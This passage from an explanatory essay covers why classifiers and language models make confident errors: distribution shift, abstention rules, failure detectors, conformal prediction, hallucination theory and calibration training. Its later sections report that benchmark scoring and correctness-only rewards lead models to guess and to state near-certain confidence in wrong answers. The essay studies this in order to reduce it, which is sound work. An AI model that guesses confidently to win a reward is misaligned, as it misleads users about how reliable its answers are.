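That conclusion seems right for comparing methods under harmful shifts, but a hospital cannot use it to estimate how likely such a shift is. If researchers keep only the benchmarks where standard training goes wrong, standard training will look bad because of how they chose the benchmarks. The existing datasets come from real hospitals and real cameras, and most of them show accuracy on the line, which is some evidence that harmful reversals are uncommon on average. But Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found several real datasets where the models that did better under training conditions did worse outside them.

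An average can also hide reversals. Suppose two models classify 1,000 images from a new hospital. Model A, which did better in training, gets 760 right, and model B gets 700. But on 750 of those images, A gets only 540 right and B gets 560. A's higher total comes from the other 250 images, where it gets 220 right and B gets 140.

In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built OODSelect, a method for finding such subsets. They trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each one got right. The method then searches for a subset of a given size on which the models' accuracy has the most negative correlation with their accuracy in the training environment. To guard against coincidence, they measured the final correlation on models not used in the search. The table gives the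 largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset where better models tend to do worse |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides from another hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Wild animals at another camera | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

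For the chest X-rays, accuracy in training had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all the images and −0.60 with accuracy on the subset. Models that did better overall tended to do worse on patients with an enlarged area around the heart or with certain conditions of the lining of the lungs. Accuracy on the images that models most often got wrong had almost no correlation with accuracy in training, so the subsets are not merely the hardest images. Randomly chosen subsets had the same positive correlation as the full data.

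This is good evidence that averages hide large groups of examples on which better models do worse, but weaker evidence that spurious correlations are the reason. If two hospitals labelled borderline X-rays differently, a model that had learned the first hospital's labelling habits more exactly would also do worse on those images at the second. The search needs the correct labels for the test images, so a hospital could not use it to predict which new patients a model will misclassify. It also looks for the subsets with the most negative correlation, so they can't show how often a patient at a typical hospital would be affected. Like the accuracy tests, the search does not measure confidence.

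### A few labelled cases from the new environment

A hospital can often label a hundred of its own cases before it starts using a model, although much of this debate assumes that nobody has labelled data from the new environment. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines what causal knowledge adds when a few such labels are available. The model developer in the study has plenty of old data, a few labelled cases from the new environment, and incomplete causal knowledge. In the paper's skin cancer example, the developer knows that one symptom looks different in the new population but is unsure whether another does. The developer can therefore choose between a model that uses only the causes and one that also uses the second symptom.

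The new cases can show which candidate is better, but only if the difference in error between them is large enough. For linear models that predict a number, Kostin and colleagues proved that the difference must be at least about

log(number of candidates) ÷ number of labelled new cases

Below that size, no algorithm can reliably take advantage of the better candidate, even with unlimited old data. Above it, their procedure can, if old data are plentiful and the mix of inputs has not changed too much. Doubling the number of labelled cases therefore lets the procedure detect a difference half as large. Simply comparing the candidates' errors on the new cases may need four times as many cases to detect a difference half as large.

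They also showed that large shifts produce large differences between the candidates, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot. When conditions change little, the developer may be unable to tell the candidates apart, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference.

A farmer could apply the same idea by digging up 100 plants in a new region and testing both models on them. If leaf colour matches health for only half of the plants, the soil-only model will get about 70 right and the model that uses the leaves about 50, which is usually a large enough difference to choose between them. The farmer should also compare each model's confidence with its accuracy. The soil-only model's confidence is 70%, close to its accuracy, while the model that uses the leaves averages 87% confidence and is wrong about half the time.

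## Can a system detect its own confident errors and abstain?

The farmer discovers a model's overconfidence by digging up plants and checking them, but a system that abstains has to identify its likely errors without access to the right answers. Current methods do this fairly well when an input looks very different from the training data, or when two categories get similar probabilities. They mostly miss errors on inputs that look normal, including many that shortcuts cause.

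### When is a referral worth its cost?

The standard rule for abstention, Chow's rule, compares two costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and referring the case to a person costs c. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average. Referral is cheaper when c is less than 1 − p, so the system should

abstain when p < 1 − c

If c is 0.2, the threshold is 80%. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, point out that the system then only needs to know whether the probability is above or below 80%. It does not need to distinguish 88% from 96%.

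*A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general rule for when some errors are worse than others: abstain if the expected loss from answering is at least as large as the loss from abstaining. Suppose the loss is 10 for a missed melanoma, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a referral. If the system gives "benign" a probability of 92%, that answer has an expected loss of 0.08 × 10 = 0.8, so the system should refer the patient. If it gives "melanoma" a probability of 92%, the expected loss is 0.08 × 1 = 0.08, so it should answer.

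The rule is optimal if p is the true probability, but in practice the system has to use the classifier's confidence instead. The cow and camel classifier shows how much difference this can make. Its confidence is 98.3% when the animal's shape and the background agree, and 86.4% when they conflict. With c = 0.1 the threshold is 90%, so it answers only when they agree. These are the results per 100 photographs:

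| Environment | Answers given | Wrong answers | Cost of Chow's rule | Cost of always answering | Cost of always referring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 72.5 | 1.25 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Background carries no information | 50 | 12.5 | 17.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Background reversed | 27.5 | 23.75 | 31 | 95 | 10 |

In the training environment, the rule costs less than either alternative. Where the background is reversed, about 24 of its 28 answers are wrong, all at 98.3% confidence, and the rule costs three times as much as sending every photograph to a person.

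*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. That can help if a classifier is more overconfident about cows than about camels, but here it is equally overconfident about both. Correcting the confidence would make the system refer every photograph. To answer some safely, it needs a score that separates wrong answers from right ones.

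### How detectors work

In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) distinguish two reasons for a model to abstain. It may be unable to reliably tell the categories apart for that kind of input (ambiguity rejection), or the input may be too different from the training examples (novelty rejection).

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used the highest softmax probability, which is the classifier's ordinary confidence, for both purposes. They measured the AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones and familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. These are some of their results:

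| Classifier | Cases to detect | AUROC | Average confidence on those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Its own wrong answers | 93% | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Photographs of scenes | 95% | 72% |
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 90% | 91% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | Weblog text | 61% | 93% |

The digit classifier's confidence on noise was 91%, but the score still helped distinguish noise from real digits because confidence on real digits was usually higher. The score worked worst on weblogs, whose text is similar to newspaper text.

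Many later detectors use a network's features, the numbers that reach its last layer. A common one computes the Mahalanobis distance from an input to the nearest category:

distance = smallest value, over all categories, of (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the input's features, μ is the average of each feature over a category's training examples, and Σ describes how the features vary around those averages. If the features are uncorrelated, the distance is the sum of the squared deviations from μ, each divided by that feature's variance. A deviation of 6 adds 9 to the distance if the feature's standard deviation is 2, but only 0.25 if it is 12. A nearest-neighbour detector instead measures the distance to the closest training examples, and a Gram detector compares statistics from many layers with their usual values.

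### Is an unfamiliar input a likely error?

Suppose a hospital's classifier was trained on scans from an old machine, and it gets 900 of the first 1,000 scans from a new machine right. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would refer all 1,000 scans for human review to catch 100 errors, and would catch none of the errors on scans from the old machine.

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, measured how far the two tasks diverge. They tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one ResNet, each trained differently on ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC of three detectors:

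| Detector | Right from wrong answers on familiar images | Unfamiliar images from familiar ones classified correctly | Unfamiliar images from familiar ones classified wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 85% | 91% | 68% |
| Nearest neighbour | 63% | 89% | 84% |
| Gram | 50% | 90% | 90% |

The Gram detector recognized unfamiliar images well but was no better than guessing at finding errors on familiar ones. Softmax confidence often failed to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network had misclassified. This may be useful in a hospital, since both kinds of image deserve a second look. Krumpl and colleagues also found that no detector was best for every network, and that training methods that improved on the standard network's accuracy could make detection worse.

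Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that changing the detector would not fix the underlying problem, because a classifier learns features that separate its own categories, and these may not separate them from anything else. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. Its AUROC was 54%, barely better than guessing, because the training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats.

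They also argue that uncertainty about the label is different from uncertainty about whether the input is familiar. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the right label is unclear even though the photograph is familiar. Detectors based on logits separated these photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of the categories, got about the same confidence as ordinary test images.

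Li and colleagues estimated the best possible performance by training a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that real detectors lack. Its AUROC on a difficult set of unfamiliar images was still more than five points short of perfect, even with features from a very large pretrained network. They call this error irreducible, but that seems too strong, since a non-linear detector might separate images that a linear one cannot.

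The usual remedies have problems of their own:

- Methods that measure disagreement among plausible models become less useful as training data grow, because the models come to agree.
- Training a network to be uncertain about a collection of unfamiliar images cost more than 10% in accuracy on altered images of the categories it was supposed to recognize.
- An added "anything else" category worked only for objects similar to the examples used to train it.

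Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, agrees that a gap exists but attributes some failures to badly built tests. One document detector had an AUROC of 33%, worse than guessing, because the supposedly unfamiliar category was in its training data. Retraining without that category raised the AUROC to 91%. This mistake probably does not explain Li and colleagues' results. Balachandran's contamination test flagged only one of 24 standard dataset pairs, and that pair appears to be difficult rather than contaminated. In 19 clean settings, detectors still did worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

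Li and colleagues conclude that a model should often classify a new hospital's images accurately instead of flagging them. That is the better goal, but flagging is still useful until someone has measured the model's accuracy at that hospital.

### When the unfamiliar input contains a familiar cue

Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested detectors on networks that had learned from Waterbirds, the dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds. The unfamiliar inputs were either scenes of land or water without these birds, or unrelated images such as house numbers. They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. The table shows how many unfamiliar images the detectors also accepted when the background matched the bird in 70% of training images:

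| Detector | Land and water scenes accepted | Unrelated images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 75% | 48% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 69% | 0.8% |
| Gram | 58% | 0.7% |

The methods that use internal features rejected nearly all the unrelated images but accepted most of the scenes. The network classified 94% of the water scenes as waterbirds. In a similar test on faces, it classified 87% of bald men as having grey hair, because most people with grey hair in the training data were men.

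A stronger spurious correlation made detection harder. A detector based on logits accepted 60% of scenes when the background was uninformative and 74% when it matched the bird 90% of the time. Results varied by about 12 points between training runs, so the size of this increase is uncertain. For house numbers, the share accepted rose from 15% to 44%.

A waterbird on land, like a camel on grass, is probably harder to detect as unusual than an empty scene, because the bird and the background both appear in the training data.

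### What the newest detectors add

In October 2026, Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, tried to find confident errors directly. They argue that most distances between features add little to softmax confidence, because the features that separate the categories already determine the confidence. Their detector, CANARY, therefore works with what is left:

1. It removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most.
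2. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the input to the 100th-nearest training example of the predicted category.
3. It combines this distance with softmax confidence, using a weight fitted on ordinary validation images.

The tests of CANARY covered five networks, each with 77 sets of damaged or unusual images. By the main measure of how well a score ranks errors below right answers, CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 of the 385 cases. None of the 19 other methods was as reliable, and the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of only 42% on a vision transformer. But CANARY's improvements were small. The AUROC for finding errors rose from 83.2% to 84.1% on the network where softmax confidence was weakest, and from 85.4% to 85.5% on the transformer.

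CANARY also can't detect an error when the input's features are typical of the wrong category. For example, if a network relies on grass to recognize cows, CANARY may miss the error when the network labels a camel on grass as a cow.

*ShiftGuard* (November 2026) also combined feature distance with confidence, but the differences from confidence alone were too small to interpret. The experiment used one dataset and one network trained once, and it did not test Shin and Kim's view that ordinary distances mostly duplicate the information in confidence. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that careful evaluations rarely find that elaborate scores detect errors better than simple ones.

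Earlier studies of medical images were no more encouraging. Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six datasets and judged failure detection far from solved. Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, also tested confidence scores under a range of distribution shifts and found that none reliably prevented unnoticed errors.

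### Abstention can widen the gap between groups

Abstention can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, explain this with a quantity called the margin, which is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. For two categories, its size is half the natural logarithm of the odds the classifier assigns to its answer, so it is zero at 50% confidence and about 1 at 88%. Abstaining below 88% confidence therefore removes every case with a margin between about −1 and 1.

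Suppose the margins in each of two groups follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier is right for 90% of one group and 40% of the other. If it abstains whenever its confidence is below 88%, its accuracy on the questions it still answers rises to 98% in the first group and falls to 32% in the second. Most margins in the second group are negative, so the most confident answers are the most likely to be wrong. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, abstention raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

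They found the same pattern in CelebA, where the task was to predict hair colour from photographs of faces. The more often the classifier abstained, the lower its accuracy on the worst group. In MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst. The results on chest X-rays were mixed. The worst group there was patients with fluid around the lungs but no chest tube or other device. Many of these patients may not yet have a diagnosis.

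When the training data had group labels, Sagawa and colleagues' method of training on the worst group's loss largely solved the problem. It made accuracy more equal across groups before any abstention, and abstention then improved accuracy in every group.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of categories instead of a single answer, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a clinic wants to include the right diagnosis at least 80% of the time and has nine labelled cases that the model did not train on. For each case it computes a score, 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis:

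0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.60, 0.95

The clinic takes the eighth-smallest score, 0.60, as its threshold. For a new patient, the set includes every diagnosis with a score of at most 0.60, meaning a probability of at least 40%. If the model gives 97% to "benign", the set contains only that diagnosis. If it gives 50% to "benign", 45% to "melanoma" and 5% to "other", the set is "benign or melanoma", which the clinic can treat as a reason to refer.

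The guarantee follows from counting. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, and if it is, the set contains the true diagnosis. The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the ten cases is equally likely, but it does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate.

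The guarantee still allows confident errors. The last of the nine scores, 0.95, came from a patient whose true diagnosis got a probability of only 5%, and another patient like this would get a set that leaves out the right diagnosis. The guarantee is also only an average over the whole population. If sets cover 92% of patients in a group that makes up 95% of the population, and 52% of the remaining 5%, the overall coverage is still 90%.

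The guarantee also does not apply separately to the cases the system answers. Suppose the system gives 40 of 100 patients a set of two diagnoses that includes the right one, and gives the other 60 a single diagnosis, which is right for 50 of them. Coverage is 90%, but a clinic that refers the 40 and acts on the single diagnoses will be wrong for 10 of the other 60, or one in six.

The guarantee can fail completely when the environment changes. With a 90% target and plenty of photographs from the training environment, conformal prediction would give the cow and camel classifier sets of one animal each. These sets would be right 95% of the time in that environment, but only 5% of the time where the background is reversed. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a conformal threshold to limit false alarms in robots, but its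 guarantee covers only successful runs under familiar conditions.

Several versions recover part of the guarantee:

- A clinic can choose a separate threshold for each group of patients, which guarantees coverage in every group it can identify and has enough labelled cases for.
- Weighted conformal prediction handles covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. If older patients make up 20% of the labelled cases but 60% of the new population, each older case gets a weight of 3 and each younger case a weight of 0.5. The guarantee is exact if the weights are, but it does not cover changes in what the inputs mean, such as a reversed background.
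- Adaptive conformal inference changes the target after each case. It brings long-run coverage to the chosen level under almost any kind of change, but it needs the right answer for each case soon afterwards.

The adaptive method updates the share of errors it allows:

new allowance = old allowance + step × (target error rate − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the last set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and a step of 0.05, one miss lowers the allowance from 10% to 5.5%, and a second lowers it to 1%. For the cow and camel classifier, every set would then contain both animals, which amounts to abstaining. Each success raises the allowance by half a percentage point, so the misses eventually return. The method controls their long-run rate, not the risk for the next photograph.

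### Watching many cases at once

A system can also look for changes in its inputs across a stream of cases, without labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested this on programs that screen text for harmful content. In 87% of 800 tests, the method raised an alarm when the inputs changed and raised no alarm on a matching stream that did not change. In the slowest combination, the alarm took about 94 steps on average, and the classifier would keep giving answers until then.

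An alarm does not show whether the change causes errors, so *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tables of data, adds a second signal based on the drop in average confidence. Under the paper's assumptions about inputs far from the familiar ones, this drop tracks the loss of accuracy.

It would be misleading for the cow and camel classifier, whose average confidence falls by only five points when its accuracy falls by ninety. If a person checked 20 of its most confident answers in that environment, about 17 would be wrong.

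## Do large language models make confident errors for the same reasons?

Large language models make confident errors partly for the same reasons as other classifiers. A language model is a classifier that runs repeatedly, each time using the text so far to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its training starts by minimizing log loss on those tokens. Language models can also learn shortcuts, and their confidence becomes less useful when the inputs change. Two further causes are new with language models. Developers' tests and rewards often favor a guess over "I don't know", and a fluent sentence looks equally certain to a reader whether the model gave it a probability of 99% or 1%.

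### Three ways to read the confidence

Researchers read a language model's confidence from its token probabilities, from a number it writes when asked, or from how often repeated answers agree.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. On a multiple-choice question the answer is a single letter, so its probability can be interpreted like an image classifier's. Free text is harder to interpret because the probability of one answer is split among its different wordings. Suppose a model gives 50% to "Paris", 30% to "It is Paris" and 15% to "The capital is Paris". The right city gets 95% in total, but no single wording gets more than 50%. In a model that reasons before it answers, the final letter can also get nearly 100% because the reasoning has already named it, even if the reasoning is unsound.

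The choice of tokens also affects how well their probabilities predict errors. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked a Llama model with 8 billion parameters whether an item's price fell between two limits. The average probability of the first few tokens separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 79%. Using the tokens that contained the answer instead gave an AUROC of 50%, no better than guessing.

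Stated confidence is easier to use because the user only has to ask for a percentage. But the model generates that percentage as text too, and only training can link it to the token probabilities or to the facts.

Checking for agreement means asking a model the same question several times. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each answer looks plausible alone, and the guessing shows only when the answers are compared. The check fails when the model makes the same mistake each time. The same model counted either two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten attempts, so one of these wrong answers got at least half the votes. An ensemble of image networks that all rely on grass can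 also agree on a wrong answer.

### Why generating text produces errors

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech proved that this stage leads to plausible falsehoods, usually called hallucinations, even if every statement in the text is true.

Their proof compares generating a statement with a simpler task, classifying a statement as valid or not. Half the test statements are true ones from the training distribution, and half are false ones chosen at random. Any language model can do this task if someone counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible false statements). Then

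error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − (number of valid statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ

where δ is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. It measures miscalibration at that one threshold.

The bound follows from the two kinds of classification mistake. One is a false statement that passes the threshold, which the model is fairly likely to generate. The other is a true statement that fails it. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the training text. In a calibrated model, 30% of the output also falls below the threshold. The model gives each statement below the threshold very little probability, so the few true ones can't account for much of that 30%, and most of it must be false.

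Suppose a person's birthday never appears in the training text, and a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the true one, which makes up half its test. The lower bound on the model's error rate is therefore 2 × 50% − 1/364 = 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.7%.

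This model's token probabilities aren't overconfident, because it gives each date 0.3% and is right 0.3% of the time. But the user sees only a date, so a perfectly calibrated guess reads like a fact. If an image classifier had reported 0.3% confidence, the user could have seen that its answer was unreliable.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining because, if rescaling the probabilities would lower the log loss, training should already have done it. Błasiok and colleagues gave much the same reason for deep networks. So a pretrained model that never makes errors can't be calibrated in this sense. A program that answers from a fixed list of facts and otherwise outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but it predicts text poorly.

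For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, they also prove that the error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen once to estimate the chance of meeting something new. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The theorem subtracts correction terms, which are larger when there is less data. With δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate in this example is about 18% for 100 million training examples and about 8% for a million.

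Some other errors occur because the model is badly suited to the task, as with simpler classifiers. In letter counting, for example, DeepSeek-V3 receives "DEEPSEEK" as a few multi-letter tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

### Why grading rewards guessing

Developers could train a finished model to answer "I don't know" more often. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this, because they give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this scoring.

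If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × penalty for a wrong answer

and "I don't know" scores zero. The table gives the expected score for answering:

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
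| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) for each wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. (For t = 75% the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule with a referral cost of 1 − t. They want test instructions to state t so that a model can adjust to it. They also want the main benchmarks that developers compete on to adopt this scoring, because they doubt that a few separate hallucination tests would outweigh the rest.

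The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. Developers also train models in ways that reduce hallucinations, and nobody can tell from a leaderboard how much each has influenced the models.

### How often current models guess

One widely quoted test, AA-Omniscience, does penalize wrong answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, launched it in November 2025. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), all but three of the models tested at launch were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

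The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". The latest figures come from its articles *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026):

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | Google | 11% |
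| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

It would be a mistake to conclude that 59% of GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are wrong. As Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* explains, the denominator is only the questions that a model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Suppose model A gets 800 of 1,000 questions right and 118 wrong, and declines 82. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions it didn't get right, is 118 ÷ 200 = 59%. Model B gets 300 right and 70 wrong, and declines 630, so its rate is 70 ÷ 700 = 10%. But 13% of the answers A gives are wrong, compared with 19% of B's. A user who relies on every answer is better off with A, despite its higher hallucination rate.

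Something like this happens in the real results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. Since the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model must get about 12% of the questions wrong, which implies a hallucination rate of around 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. A program that always declined to answer would have a rate of zero.

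The rate is also weak evidence of how sure a model was. With a penalty of 1, the best strategy is to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that follows this strategy perfectly will still give many wrong answers, and a hospital would probably want a much higher threshold.

Still, the differences between models suggest that developers can do a lot about guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort, compared with 11% at high effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without a loss of accuracy. (The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra isn't directly comparable with that 51%, because version 1.1 of the test dropped questions that had become too easy.)

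### What later training does to calibration

After pretraining, developers usually train a model further on people's preferences between answers, on automatic checks of its answers, or both. The classic evidence that this can harm calibration comes from OpenAI's 2023 charts for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model was well calibrated, but the model was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Pretraining mostly uses each text once or a few times, so it avoids the repeated passes that made older image networks overconfident. Later training has a different objective and may not preserve good calibration.

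Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, provide newer evidence about stated confidence. They trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters on maths problems, with a reward for right answers only. They then tried their own method, CALIBER, which also rewards accurate confidence. These are the results for the larger model on maths and on three kinds of question absent from the training:

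| Questions | ECE before | ECE, right answers only | ECE, CALIBER | Accuracy, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.137 | 0.162 | 0.022 | 82% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.248 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 58% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.298 | 0.418 | 0.111 | 57% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.887 | 0.942 | 0.399 | 5% |

Rewarding the model only for correct answers raised its accuracy on GPQA from 54% to 60% but made its calibration much worse. An ECE of 0.40 at that accuracy implies that the model stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer, and the AUROC of its stated confidence was 50%. That makes sense, since the reward did not depend on the confidence it stated. The experiment doesn't involve human preferences, so it can't explain the GPT-4 result, but it supports Kalai and colleagues' broader point that models learn what the scoring rewards.

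CALIBER asks for confidence twice, before the model reasons and after it answers, and gives each number its own target. Suppose the model solves a problem on three of eight attempts. Before reasoning, the right confidence is 37.5% on every attempt. After answering, the target is 100% on the three successful attempts and 0% on the other five. The reward for each number is

1 − (stated confidence − target)²

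which is the Brier score turned into a reward. A separate reward for right answers stops the model from earning full marks by giving wrong answers with 0% confidence.

The double question seems to matter mostly on unfamiliar material. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, the 7-billion-parameter model was slightly better calibrated on maths, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024 instead of 0.028, but ECE was higher for both models on all three other sets.

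The method has clear limits. On GPQA, it reduced the smaller model's ECE from 0.419 to 0.093, but the AUROC stayed at 58%. Much as with temperature scaling, the model stated lower confidence but became no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. On SimpleQA, the larger model still stated an average confidence of about 45% while getting 5% of answers right. The researchers also used the same 1,000 maths questions to choose which version of each model to report and to measure its performance, so the maths results probably look slightly better than they should. They trained only on maths problems with numerical answers, which a program can check far more easily than anyone can check a difficult diagnosis.

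### Cues and missing evidence

Language models fine-tuned as classifiers learn shortcuts in almost the same way as other classifiers. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, trained two models of about a billion parameters to tell positive sentences from negative ones. When 99% of the training sentences followed a pattern in which negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case, the Llama model got only 49.0% of ordinary sentences right, compared with 93.2% when none did. Another cue, a speaker's name at the start of the sentence, did less harm to the other model, Gemma, which still got 84.2% right. These results measure accuracy and don't show how confident the models were in their errors.

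Most users don't fine-tune a model, but cues in the question can still affect the answer. Huang and colleagues replaced the symbols that label the options in MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The Llama model's accuracy fell from 65% to 60%, and the AUROC of its confidence fell from 81% to 71%. The questions and answers had not changed, so this would not have affected a model that had learned only the subject matter.

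The medical benchmark MedGuard makes a similar edit to patient descriptions. UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026) reports that researchers gave 16 models cases that differed only in the patient's sex, race or ethnicity. They asked the models to predict the risk of death in 50 questions and the cost of care in another 50. A model passed if its prediction stayed the same. The average score for race was 0.11, and no model scored above 0.5. Adding instructions to behave safely helped little and inconsistently.

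As with an edited X-ray, a changed answer is good evidence that the model uses the cue, but it doesn't prove that the model made an error. Death rates differ between men and women, so for some cases a different prediction could be more accurate. The test also doesn't measure how confident the models were.

Missing evidence may matter more than misleading cues. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested models on written multiple-choice questions about radiology, with and without relevant evidence written by clinicians. The averages across models were:

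| | Without the evidence | With the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 73.5% | 94.1% |
| High-risk errors | 12.0% | 2.6% |
| Dangerous overconfidence | 8.0% | 1.6% |

If the last row is a share of all answers, then about 30% of the wrong answers were dangerously overconfident without the evidence and 27% with it. The evidence prevented many errors, but the remaining ones were nearly as likely to be overconfident. The evidence was also the best possible, whereas a hospital's search system will sometimes retrieve the wrong document.

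The study also found that the quality of the evidence and the conditions of use affected safety more than model size or extra computing time did, and that higher accuracy from scaling does not by itself show that a system is safer. These findings do not show that larger models make more confident errors, and they apply only to written questions, not to reading scans.

### Looking inside the model

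If the output is an unreliable guide, the numbers inside the model might be a better one. Huang and colleagues tested this on tasks where earlier research had already worked out roughly how a model gets its answer. For the price question, the model compares the price with the lower limit and with the upper limit, and then combines the results. Their best method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether it is still doing so:

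1. Run the model on a new question and record the internal numbers that represent one of these comparisons.
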